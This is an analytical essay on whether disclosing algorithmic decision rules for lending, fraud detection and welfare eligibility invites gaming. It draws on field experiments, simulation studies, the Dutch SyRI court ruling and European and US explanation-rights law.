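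Participants' behaviour was consistent with gaming the rules. When they could see the formula, 75 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38 per cent when they couldn't. Participants who couldn't see the formula often guessed it wrong. For example, those trying to look like high earners sent more texts on average, although the rule rewarded sending fewer. That estimate is imprecise, and few of the individual changes were statistically significant even when the formula was disclosed.

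### How far the Kenyan figures generalise

The rules were weak even before anyone gamed them, because phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence. For intelligence, paying everyone 500 shillings would have been wrong by $5 each time, and the researchers expected the standard rule to be wrong by $4.97 even if nobody responded to it. The 23 per cent rise was therefore on top of an already large error. If we treat the averages as describing a single rule, the same added squared error would have raised a $2 error to about $3.35, or by two-thirds. A lender with an accurate model could thus see its error rise by more than 23 per cent.

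On the other hand, the choice of targets may have exaggerated the loss. Björkegren and colleagues preferred targets for which the two kinds of rule differed, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming. One target was the number of texts a participant had sent in an earlier week, which presumably led to a rule that rewarded texting, the easiest behaviour to change. For income alone, disclosing the standard rule raised its error only from $3.55 to $3.68, a difference well within statistical noise.

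Participants also had little to gain under the income rule. They could in theory earn 1,000 shillings, but the response formula implies that the best response to the disclosed standard rule would have earned a typical participant about 5 shillings (5 US cents) more. The average payment under disclosed standard rules was about $4, close to the size of a typical Kenyan digital loan. Someone seeking a mortgage would have much more reason to study the formula and could spend months acting on it. Each rule here lasted a week, which left little time for participants to learn from one another or for advisers to start selling tips.

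A further check makes the headline estimate of the accuracy lost to disclosure less certain, but casts less doubt on the strategy-robust rule's advantage. Some participants had earlier been paid for behaviours that a later rule also rewarded, and this practice might have affected how they responded. When the researchers excluded them, the strategy-robust rule still had a lower error under disclosure than the standard rule ($4.11 against $4.68). But the standard rule's error was now higher when the rule was secret ($5.12) than when it was disclosed. The estimate for the secret rule has a standard error of $0.45, so this is not evidence that disclosure improves accuracy.

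The behavioural model overestimated how much gaming would harm standard rules. It predicted an error of $7.78 under disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. For strategy-robust rules it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage heavy gaming, and may not need precise estimates of how hard each behaviour is to manipulate.

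Leaving out the features that are easiest to change might work almost as well as a strategy-robust rule. The appendix simulates this with standard rules limited to the half of the features that are hardest to change. For income, the predicted error under disclosure was $3.60, compared with $3.88 for the unrestricted standard rule and $3.59 for the strategy-robust one. For intelligence, the restricted rule did slightly worse than the unrestricted one. A decision-maker would still need to know which features are easy to change, and asking people is a cheap but rough way to find out. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the difficulty of changing each feature, as estimated from the experiment. Rules built from those answers still captured most of the simulated improvement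 for income, but made no real difference for intelligence.

All of these results are for rules with three features and simple weights. They don't directly estimate how much accuracy would be lost with a credit model that has many interacting features, or with the partial explanations lenders usually provide.

### When the stakes are real

Social programmes offer evidence from larger stakes and longer periods. Colombia's government used a household poverty score, Sisben, to decide who qualified for benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at the eligibility threshold at about the time that local officials received the formula. Many more households scored just on the qualifying side than just beyond it. The theory predicts this bunching when people do only as much as they need to pass.

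The break was larger in municipalities with more competitive mayoral elections, which suggests that officials were manipulating scores to win votes. Families could benefit without understanding the formula or knowing that anyone had changed their answers. Withholding the formula from applicants would not have prevented this, because the leak that mattered was to the people collecting the data. The study can't isolate the effect of disclosure as an experiment would, since other things may have changed at the same time, but ordinary changes in poverty would not easily explain a break exactly at the threshold.

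Households answering a survey can lie, unlike the Kenyan participants, whose texts were counted by the app. It matters whether households lie or change how they live. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, distinguished the two responses in Indonesia, where the government decides who receives aid partly from a census of household assets. In randomly chosen provinces, the census included extra questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards. This gave households a hint that these items might count against them, without revealing any formula.

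Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions in a separate survey, an effect that later faded. Yet television sales did not fall, and neither did actual ownership of SIM cards. Most likely, some people hid televisions from the survey and few, if any, went without one. Survey answers alone would have suggested that people were buying fewer televisions. Both responses would be gaming, since a family without a television is no poorer in the sense relevant to the programme. But going without a television deprives the family of something it wanted, whereas a false answer mainly damages the data, and officials can reduce false answers by checking them against other records.

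### Moving towards a wrong score

Disclosure can also change the behaviour of people who aren't trying to obtain a better decision. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2024) showed people erroneous algorithmic scores that predicted their own behaviour, and people who saw the scores moved their behaviour towards the prediction. They found the pattern consistent with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen, and with people using the score as an excuse to behave more selfishly.

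Disclosing a score can make it look more accurate than it was if people respond to a bad score by behaving as it predicts. If a lender told safe borrowers that they were likely to default, some might take repayment less seriously and default, and the lender's records would then appear to confirm the warning. This differs from gaming, which lowers a rule's measured accuracy after disclosure, and the borrowers gain nothing from the lender by responding this way.

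## Does keeping a classifier secret prevent gaming?

The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns to choose which ones to audit, and keeps both the formula and the scores secret. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) set out the usual defence of this policy, which is that taxpayers who knew what attracts an audit, and knew that their returns lacked it, could cheat with little fear of detection. Credit bureaus and card companies defend their secrecy in much the same way.

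Secrecy makes gaming less attractive because an applicant can't be sure it will work. In the earlier lending example, a loan is worth 3 to her and each point on her score costs 0.5, so she will add up to 6 points to reach a published threshold. If she thinks her plan has a 50% chance of working, it is worth 1.5 to her, and she will add at most 3 points. She may also guess the rule wrong, as participants in the Kenyan experiment did when they sent more texts under a hidden rule that rewarded sending fewer.

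Applicants who deserve the loan face the same obstacles as cheats, so a secret rule's accuracy depends on how many of each it turns away.

### Guessing the rule from other people's results

People usually know something about an important rule, even a secret one. In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected credit records from volunteers to try to reconstruct the secret formula for the SCHUFA credit score. Some applicants share what they know with friends.

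*Strategic Classification in the Dark* examines a firm that expects some gaming but keeps its rule secret. The firm raises its threshold as if applicants knew the rule exactly, but they respond to an estimate based on other people's results. The paper calls this firm optimistic because it trusts that applicants with a good estimate will behave nearly as they would if they knew the rule.

The lending example shows how that trust can fail. The lender still wants to approve everyone with a true score of at least 10. To do that, it needs a threshold of 16 if everyone knows the rule, and 10 if nobody changes anything.

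| What applicants believe about the threshold | Lowest true score that passes at 10 | Lowest true score that passes at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so they change nothing | 10 | 16 |
| One point too low | 10 | 16 |
| The exact figure | 4 | 10 |
| One point too high | 5 | 11 |

When the threshold is 16, an estimate of 15 does as much harm as knowing nothing about it. Applicants with true scores from 9 to 15 pay to reach exactly 15, those between 15 and 16 leave their scores alone, and the lender refuses them all. An estimate of 17 does much less harm, because only applicants between 10 and 11 give up. Some applicants could aim higher to allow for error, but someone with a true score of 10 can't, because reaching 16 already costs as much as the loan is worth.

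With the threshold of 10, low guesses are harmless, but exact or high ones let in many undeserving people. A lender that keeps its rule secret could therefore do well with the ordinary threshold, but only if it knew that applicants would stay ignorant of the rule or guess low. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* acknowledges that a secret rule can sometimes be more accurate than the best disclosed one.

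The paper defines the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to their estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the real rule. If *f* is the rule and *f̂* is the estimate, the price of opacity is err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*). If it is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by disclosing the rule.

For some people, the firm's decision depends on whether the rule is secret. The paper proves that the firm would approve all of them under disclosure but refuses them when they have to guess the rule. Secrecy therefore adds an error for each deserving person in this group and removes one for each undeserving person. The disclosed rule would have approved the undeserving ones by mistake, so their share of the population can't exceed that rule's error rate. If the whole group's share is more than twice that error rate, the deserving people must outnumber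 the undeserving, and secrecy must reduce accuracy. For instance, if a disclosed rule is wrong about 5 per cent of people, this happens once secrecy changes the outcome for more than 10 per cent.

The researchers estimated how much accuracy the firm loses by keeping its classifier secret, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Each simulated applicant saw a sample of other people's features and decisions, fitted a simple rule to them, and changed her own features to suit that rule. With small samples, the loss was about 9 percentage points, and the firm did as badly as if nobody had changed anything. With 4,096 examples per applicant, far more than anyone could collect from friends, the loss was still about 4 points. Even with large samples, many applicants changed their features in the right direction but not enough to reach the threshold.

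With the smallest samples, roughly half of the deserving applicants missed out on a loan because the classifier was secret. People with few connections see few examples, so they are the most likely to lose loans this way.

The loan requests are real, but the responses are modeled. Borrowers count as "deserving" if Prosper's own risk score for them was good, whether or not they repaid. In the Kenyan experiment, which observed real responses, the strategy-robust rule by contrast made smaller errors when it was secret. Nobody there had to reach a threshold, which may be why imprecise guesses did less harm.

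### Learning from old rules

Applicants can also rely on outdated rules. Universities often publish their cutoff scores from past years, and new applicants prepare with those in mind.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a decision-maker that sees people one at a time and can revise its rule as it goes. Each person knows every earlier rule but not the current one. She gives the latest of these earlier rules a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. From the features she can reach, she picks those that the largest weighted share of earlier rules would have accepted. If γ is close to 0, she relies almost entirely on the latest rule she knows, and if it is close to 1, she treats all the earlier rules almost equally.

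For example, an applicant might have time to raise either her maths mark or her writing mark to 80, but not both. For thirty years the university has required 80 in maths. It now decides that writing is the better guide and requires 80 in writing instead, but publishes each year's cutoff only after that year's decisions. If γ is 0.9, the first seven cohorts after the switch will still prepare for maths, and the university will turn away capable students who could have met the new requirement. If it had announced the change, the first cohort would have prepared for writing. In general, the delay grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in this case.

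A second factor, *k*ᵢₙ, is the largest number of different starting points from which people can arrive at the same set of features. It matters because the decision-maker has to learn from its mistakes. If people who can't pass leave their features alone, a mistaken refusal shows exactly what kind of person the rule wrongly refuses. But people who act on outdated beliefs may change their features and still be refused, and the decision-maker sees only the changed features. If *k*ᵢₙ is 20, a person with those features could have had as many as 20 different starting points.

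Shao and colleagues prove that secrecy can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1−γ) in some situations and by *k*ᵢₙ in others. They also give a method that limits the increase to roughly the product of the two.

These results describe the least favourable sequence of applicants, and they assume that the decision-maker doesn't randomise and that some rule would classify everyone correctly. A decision-maker that used this perfect rule from the start would make no mistakes, with or without secrecy, so the extra mistakes come from searching for a better rule and switching to it. The *k*ᵢₙ factor also appears under a disclosed rule if people who have no chance of passing change their features anyway. Still, the results are a warning to any institution that keeps changing a secret rule to stay ahead of cheats while honest people are also trying to meet it.

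### When disclosure makes applicants better

A firm may gain from disclosure even if applicants immediately game part of the rule. In *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) model an employer that uses two features: a causal one, such as training, that makes people more productive, and a correlational one that predicts productivity without affecting it. The correlational feature could be Cofone and Strandburg's example of a weak predictor, in which a software company screens engineers by whether they subscribe to computer magazines.

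Able candidates find training easier than less able ones, but anyone can subscribe to a magazine at almost no cost. While the rule is secret, candidates know that training counts but don't know that magazine subscriptions do too. Able candidates are more likely to have a subscription already, which helps them stand out, so they do little training. Once the firm discloses the rule, everyone subscribes, so subscriptions no longer distinguish able candidates, who now have to train to stand out.

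Suppose the job is worth 10 to every candidate, and a unit of training costs able candidates 1 and less able ones 2. The firm can then require slightly more than 5 units. Training would cost less able candidates more than the job is worth, so only able ones train, and the firm now identifies everyone correctly despite having lost a useful feature. The able candidates may be worse off, though. If 2 units would have got them the job under secrecy, disclosure costs them about 3 more.

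If training costs both groups nearly the same, both will train and the firm can't tell them apart. It hires them all, and it still gains if training raises productivity enough.

Wang and colleagues find that the firm and the candidates usually disagree about disclosure, although both prefer it under some conditions. They also find that a firm can have more reason to disclose when its correlational feature predicts well, because able candidates then have the least reason to train. The journal version, *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, reports that the results hold under several extensions of the model.

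The employer has to know that training makes people more productive, and Miller and colleagues showed that past records alone can't establish this. If training were only a sign of ability, disclosure could still sort the candidates, but the candidates would be paying for courses that didn't make them better at the job.

### Revealing part of the rule

A decision-maker can also disclose a rule in part. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a firm that announces a set of possible rules and privately chooses which one to use. In the paper's example, an employer tells applicants that a coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. A candidate who wants to be certain of passing has to prepare for both. This takes little effort for someone already good at both, but it may take too much for someone good at only one.

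The model assumes that people are cautious and change their features only if doing so guarantees approval under every rule in the set. Suppose the lender announces that its threshold is somewhere between 10 and 22, but uses 10. Reaching 22 is worth the cost only for applicants with true scores of at least 16. Everyone else leaves their score alone, so the lender approves exactly those with true scores of 10 or more. Applicants between 10 and 16 get loans without spending anything to raise their scores, while those between 16 and 22 spend up to 3 on an increase they didn't need.

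A lender that could announce any set of possible rules might choose one so broad that nobody would respond, making the announcement useless to applicants. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore include a regulator that limits the set, for example by capping the number of rules in it or the range of possible weights for each feature.

Announcing several scoring rules can do more than announcing a range of thresholds. Each rule may have a straight boundary, but cautious people have to satisfy every rule, so they respond as if the boundary had corners. On artificial data designed with such a boundary, a single disclosed strategy-robust rule classified 88.4 per cent of people correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5 per cent with two possible rules and to 99.2 per cent with three.

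More ambiguity isn't always better. In another simulation, the burden on deserving people fell as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately. On US employment records with simulated responses, accuracy stopped improving before ambiguity reached the permitted maximum. When the researchers designed a rule for full disclosure and made it vague only afterwards, its accuracy quickly fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance on those data.

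The results depend heavily on people being cautious. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, according to Hikri and Rosenfeld. In that paper, too, the decision-maker releases a set of classifiers that includes the real one, but people assign a probability to each classifier and choose what gives them the best result on average. The decision-maker shares those probabilities, and its classifier is fixed in advance.

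If the lender announced that its threshold was either 10 or 22, and applicants thought these equally likely, reaching 10 would be worth 1.5 to someone below it. Applicants with true scores from 7 to 10 would raise their scores to 10 and get loans they didn't deserve. Disclosing the threshold of 10 would have given loans to everyone with a true score of 4 or more, so the vague announcement would halve the range of mistaken approvals.

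The effect may not last with either kind of applicant, because people who hear that the lender keeps approving scores of 11 will soon stop worrying about 22.

### Three tests for a claim about gaming

Cofone and Strandburg accept that disclosure can lead to gaming, but they argue that institutions exaggerate the threat, sometimes to avoid scrutiny. When an institution can't directly observe what it cares about, it measures a proxy instead. Cofone and Strandburg propose judging each disclosure by how closely the proxy tracks the real criterion, how easily people can alter the proxy, and whether altering it leads to a wrong decision.

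They apply the first test to an invented parole algorithm that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again. The parole board wants to know whether she will commit a violent crime. Rearrest is a loose proxy for this, because police also arrest people for minor offences, and where people live affects whether they are arrested. A prisoner can't change what the algorithm predicts, so telling her that it predicts arrests gives her no way to game it. The disclosure would let the public debate whether arrests are the right thing to predict.

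A loose proxy becomes a problem when people can control it, as with the magazine subscriptions. Cofone and Strandburg suggest that the software company instead use grades in software engineering courses, which candidates can improve mainly by learning software engineering.

How easily people can alter a proxy depends partly on what they would have to give up. A drug courier who learns that last-minute cash tickets attract attention can book early with a credit card, but paying cash leaves less of a trail, and booking late may suit the trade. People can also falsify the data, though this is harder if the institution gets it from third parties.

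Cofone and Strandburg also argue that complex models are hard to game because people usually have to change many features together. This argument is good when applied to publishing a formula, but weaker for counterfactual explanations, which can tell an applicant exactly which combination of changes would work.

Genuine improvement, such as starting to pay debts on time because lenders count it, passes the third test. Cofone and Strandburg add, more controversially, that fooling an algorithm can correct its errors. If a parole board wants to detain only people likely to be violent, a non-violent prisoner who hides a drug addiction may get the release that the board's own policy would give her. (The board may, of course, take a different view of a prisoner who lies to it.)

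Credit utilisation does badly on all three tests if an applicant can lower it just by asking for a higher card limit. A record of late payments does much better, since she can't erase it and can improve it only by paying on time from now on.

Cofone and Strandburg suggest that institutions could often list a model's features without giving the weights, as banks and credit bureaus do. Outsiders could then object to a feature that shouldn't be there. Withholding the weights offers less protection against gaming when it is obvious which way to change a feature. An applicant who sees "credit utilisation" on the list can guess that lower is better, and she needs the weight only to judge whether lowering her utilisation is worth the effort.

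### The few who do most of the damage

Even if most people would never game a disclosed rule, a few determined people can do most of the damage. This is the best reply to Cofone and Strandburg, who quote the legal scholar William Stuntz on the most dangerous terrorists: "Whatever information they have, they will use."

Error rates can hide this problem. Suppose ten out of 10,000 applicants use a disclosed rule to borrow $30,000 each with no intention of repaying. The error rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the lender loses $300,000. If secrecy stopped all ten but led to 400 good applicants being refused by mistake, it would still save the lender money as long as each mistaken refusal cost the lender less than $750, a figure that excludes the applicants' own losses.

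But determined people are also the most likely to discover a secret rule. The fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender didn't need a published rule. Secrecy works best against such people when each attempt is expensive or reveals little. A tax evader files once a year and can't easily tell whether he escaped an audit because of the formula or by luck, but a thief with a batch of stolen card numbers can quickly find out which payments go through. Neither Stuntz's remark nor Cofone and Strandburg's argument includes an estimate of how much damage these people do or how much of it secrecy prevents.

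Whether secrecy helps also depends on whether honest people have to adjust to the rule. Someone buying groceries with her card isn't trying to satisfy a fraud detector, so keeping its rule secret doesn't misdirect her efforts. Loan and university applicants do prepare for decisions, and a secret rule can waste their effort. For them, secrecy is more likely to improve accuracy if the institution doesn't need deserving applicants to change their features, or if it can predict what applicants will guess and set its threshold accordingly. Secrecy is much less appealing if disclosure would lead people to repay debt or learn a useful skill, because the institution would be hiding information that could give it better applicants.

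## What can a fraud detection system disclose, and what does the law require?

Secrecy is easiest to defend in fraud detection. Explaining a lending model can lead an applicant to pay off debt, and even an applicant who games the rules may still intend to repay the loan. A thief with a stolen card never intends to pay, so anything he learns from an explanation helps him do damage. Because he has no honest way to qualify, he can respond only by giving up or getting better at avoiding detection.

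A thief can also try many times. Suppose a card company blocks online purchases above a secret amount somewhere between $0 and $1,000. A thief with a batch of stolen card numbers tries $500, then $250 or $750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range. After ten attempts, using at most ten cards, he knows the limit to within a dollar. A rule that combines amount, time of day, shop and device would take many more attempts to work out. An explanation would help him more with such a rule, because he could learn from it which of the four to change.

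Only one thief has to do this work, because he can sell the answer to others. A card company that explains a blocked payment to one customer should assume that the explanation will reach anyone willing to pay for it.

Fraud models also depend on signals that are easy to change. A card company has only a moment to decide whether to approve a payment, and it mostly sees details such as the amount, time and delivery address. None of these makes a payment fraudulent, and the thief chooses nearly all of them. Such signals do badly on all three of Cofone and Strandburg's tests.

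### The people a detector wrongly flags

Because fraud is rare, even a good detector may flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 of 100,000 payments are fraudulent, and a detector catches 80 of them but also flags 0.5 per cent of the honest payments. That is about 500 honest payments, so roughly 86 per cent of its flags are mistakes.

The harm is usually small for a card payment, because the customer can confirm the purchase by phone. It is much greater when a benefits agency opens an investigation. Suppose an agency suspects a woman who lives alone of hiding a partner, because a former tenant is still registered at her address. She could clear this up with a letter if she knew about the registration, but if she knows only that she is under suspicion, she has nothing specific to rebut.

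Telling her about the entry would do little to help people commit fraud. Someone who is cheating already knows who lives with him, and would learn only that the agency compares addresses, which he has probably guessed. Knowing the cutoff for opening an investigation would help him more, though it would be almost no use to her. An agency could therefore show people the records it used about them and still keep its cutoff and weights secret.

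### Catching people who lie

Rather than hide its rule, an institution can try to catch people who fake their features. Barsotti, Koçer and Santos (2022), in *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification*, simulated a bank whose applicants each have a real value for a feature such as income and a declared value, both from 0 to 1. The bank decides based on the declared value, but repayment depends on the real one. A refused applicant can raise both values by improving, or only the declared value by lying.

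If *f* is the size of the lie, the bank detects it with probability *d* = *f*^(1/*ϕ*), where a higher *ϕ* means better checks. Large lies are easier to catch than small ones. An applicant who declares enough to pass expects to gain

(1 − *d*)·*b* − *c*ᵢ·Δ − *c*_f·*f* − *d*·*c*_d,

where *b* is the value of the loan, Δ is the real improvement, and the three costs are for improving, faking and being caught. In one of the paper's main settings, the loan is worth 1, improving costs 3 per unit, faking costs 1.5 per unit, and getting caught costs 4.5. For an applicant who is 0.1 below a threshold that she knows exactly, the formula gives:

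| | Weak checks (*ϕ* = 1/3) | Stronger checks (*ϕ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bank catches a lie of 0.1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected gain from lying | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Gain from improving | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With weak checks, everyone up to about 0.43 points below the threshold tries to pass, and all of them lie at least in part. With stronger checks, nobody lies, and those within a third of a point of the threshold improve.

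A liar who knows the exact threshold can tell the smallest lie that works, which is also the hardest to catch. In the simulations, exact disclosure increased the number of undeserving people approved. The increase was smaller when vaguer information led some applicants to misjudge the threshold, and effective checks eliminated the increase even under exact disclosure.

Barsotti and colleagues also let some applicants partly copy the average change made by a random sample of others, which reduced the number of undeserving approvals. Applicants just below the threshold raised their declared values too little because they copied people who were too far below it to bother lying. Applicants far below it copied the liars and lied more, but still not enough to pass. This result offers little reassurance about organised fraud, because a fraud ring would copy the attempts that worked rather than the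 average.

### When the institution responds

The simulated bank never changes its rule, whereas *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models lenders and applicants who both adapt. It uses evolutionary game theory, which tracks how a strategy spreads when it does better than average. Good applicants would repay as they are, and the rest are bad unless they improve. A moderate lender approves good applicants as they are, but bad applicants can fool it by faking. A strict lender catches the fakers but refuses good applicants unless they spend money to look better.

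In the main setting, half of the applicants are good. A lender gains 10 from a repaid loan and loses 50 on a bad one. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant, improving costs 5, and faking costs 1. From every starting mix the researchers tried, all lenders became strict, all good applicants paid the extra cost, and bad applicants kept faking even though it no longer worked. Lenders can therefore create the burden on honest applicants that Milli and colleagues described without planning to. Moderate lending could survive only if more than 50/(50 + 10), or 83 per cent, of applicants were good.

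The outcome was very different when moderate lenders could also detect faking. From 96 per cent of starting mixes, lenders ended up moderate, good applicants faced no extra cost, and bad applicants made real improvements.

The researchers then went back to assuming that moderate lenders could be fooled. This time, strict lenders told refused applicants how to qualify and still caught any who faked. Bad applicants improved in most cases, but good ones usually still paid the extra cost. Some starting mixes led to a cycle in which lenders relaxed, applicants faked more, lenders tightened, and applicants went back to improving.

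Lenders could do worse by reacting faster. With 85 per cent good applicants and a gain of 20 from each repaid loan, 30 per cent of starting mixes ended with moderate lenders approving fakers. When lenders adapted five times as fast, this rose to 52 per cent. The equations suggest that this happens because strict lenders lose business from good applicants who haven't yet adapted, so quick lenders relax their standards before those applicants adapt, and the fakers benefit. In that outcome, a lender earns an average of 9.5 per applicant, compared with 17 if all lenders had become strict.

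This isn't a good reason for a fraud team to update its model slowly. In the paper, lenders adapt only by switching between two levels of strictness, whereas a fraud team retrains mainly to recognise new tricks. Couto and colleagues also acknowledge that earlier work with a single decision-maker found faster updating reduced risk.

A bigger problem for applying either paper to fraud detection is that both assume disclosure never makes the checks less effective. This is reasonable for a lender, which can announce that it considers income without revealing how it spots forged payslips. A card company can't separate the two, because the rule in its fraud model is also the check. Publishing the rule would lower *ϕ*, which is what made disclosure safe in the simulations.

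Public agencies often separate the rules people must follow from the methods used to check compliance. US tax law is public, although the formula for choosing audits is secret, and people can read the conditions for a benefit without knowing how the agency chooses whom to investigate. A Dutch court had to consider how much of this selection process a government may hide.

### SyRI

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) was a Dutch government system that linked official records to find possible benefit, tax and labour-law fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and health insurance. The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that these categories left out.

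A processing agency replaced names with codes and compared the records with a risk model. It sent the matches to government analysts, who decided which justified a risk report to the participating bodies. A report could stay on a register for two years, and its subject might never learn of it unless she asked.

Several civil-society organisations sued, and during the case the state described the model in outline. The model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and produced a possible match when the total reached a cutoff. Parliamentary papers had also given a few examples, such as benefit recipients who lived together but were registered at different addresses, or someone whose bank balance had grown exponentially within a year. But the state did not disclose the model itself, its indicators, the evidence that they worked, or which data it had used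 in any particular project.

The state's reason was that people could adjust their conduct if they knew. This would be a real danger for some indicators. If a model treated very low water use as a sign that nobody lived at an address, a claimant could leave a tap running. Other indicators are harder to game. A couple who secretly live together could remove the mismatch in their addresses by registering at the same one, but that would reveal that they live together. The data also came from government records, which are harder to falsify than answers on a form.

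The court ruled in February 2020 that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fraud was a serious problem, citing uncontested estimates that included €153 million in social security fraud, and that the state could use new technology against it. But it found the system too hard to verify. The court could not check the state's claim that the model was a simple decision tree, see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, or tell whether the safeguards were enough to prevent discrimination. Discrimination was a serious concern because the state had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it regarded as problem areas. The court also objected to the amount of data used and the lack of independent review before each project.

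The court held that the law gave too little protection because it provided neither insight into the model nor other safeguards to make up for the secrecy. It recorded the state's argument about evasion without deciding whether it was true. The judgment is therefore narrower than Human Rights Watch (2020) suggested when it reported that the court was "not persuaded" that the authorities had to hide how the model worked. The ruling leaves room for a model that stays secret from the public but is open to independent auditors.

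The court also refused to order the state to release the models used in two SyRI projects. It said the ruling against the legislation did not itself oblige the state to disclose them, and that the claimants could seek them through a separate procedure in the administrative courts. The state therefore lost the right to use SyRI but did not have to reveal how it worked. The state did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued.

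The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has since used the same argument to withhold information about a model's errors. The department uses machine learning to select some claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check for fraud. In 2024, it released an internal fairness analysis under freedom of information law. The analysis found that the model wrongly selected people from some groups more often than others. The department blacked out details including which age groups were affected, and officials said this was to stop fraudsters gaming the system.

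An ordinary claimant can't use this information to game the model, because she can't change her age. A gang with stolen identities could choose ones from an age group that the model rarely flags, so the argument has some merit. But someone who wanted to show that the model discriminated would need the details that the department removed.

### Legal duties to explain

The main duties come from two European Union laws and one US law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, the AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. None lists gaming as a reason to withhold an explanation, though two could allow it. The table shows the law as of October 2026.

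| Law | Who can get an explanation | Accepted grounds for withholding it | Room for a gaming argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | People subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Trade secrets and other people's rights, weighed case by case; restrictions set by legislation | Through trade secrecy, or legislation on crime, tax or social security |
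| AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person made it | Exceptions in other EU or national law | Only through those exceptions |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Applicants refused credit | No exception for gaming or trade secrets, but brief reasons are enough | None |

### The GDPR and trade secrets

Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good. The firm told her it had given certain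 social and demographic data equal weight, and claimed trade secrecy protected the rest.

An Austrian court appointed an expert to say what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the woman's data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule over about a year, so that the woman could check all this.

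The Court of Justice ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. It did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty. The Court suggested that telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result could be enough.

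This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so it reveals much less of the model than the formula would, but it still gives a target to an applicant who wants to game the decision.

The Court rejected Austria's general rule that a person has no right of access if access would compromise a business secret. A firm that wants to withhold something must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court added, citing the GDPR's recitals, that this weighing should not end in a refusal to provide any information.

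The judgment doesn't discuss gaming, but a company could raise it as part of a trade-secret claim. Under EU law, a trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret, and a fraud model that stops working once thieves understand it seems to meet that requirement. The company would still have to show the material to the authority or court and accept its decision.

A public agency would find it harder to show commercial value. It would do better to rely on Article 23 of the GDPR, which lets EU or national legislation restrict the right to an explanation for purposes that include detecting crime and protecting tax and social security systems. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and respect the essence of the right. Where relevant, the legislation must also require that people be told about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat its purpose. A legislature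 could therefore restrict explanations that would help fraudsters evade detection, but courts may still strike down a system if its legislation has too few safeguards, as happened with SyRI.

Many fraud systems may fall outside Article 15(1)(h) because they only flag people for investigation and a human makes the decision. The Hague court left open whether a SyRI risk report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, however, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a fraud score that investigators almost always follow might count as one. Either way, people have a separate right under the GDPR to see the personal data an organisation holds about them, which may be enough to reveal a wrong address. Legislation under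 Article 23 can restrict that right as well.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, such as when a loan officer relies on a credit score. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mostly matters for decisions that aren't fully automated, which the GDPR doesn't cover in this way.

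The EU AI Act's right to an explanation doesn't cover someone flagged by a bank's fraud detector. The right applies only to systems in Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses, and as Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, points out, the entry for credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The bank therefore has no duty under this right to explain the flag, whether or not an explanation would enable gaming. Annex III separately includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. A welfare-fraud model might fall under that entry if its output affected someone's payments, but the case for including it is weaker if it only selects people for a check.

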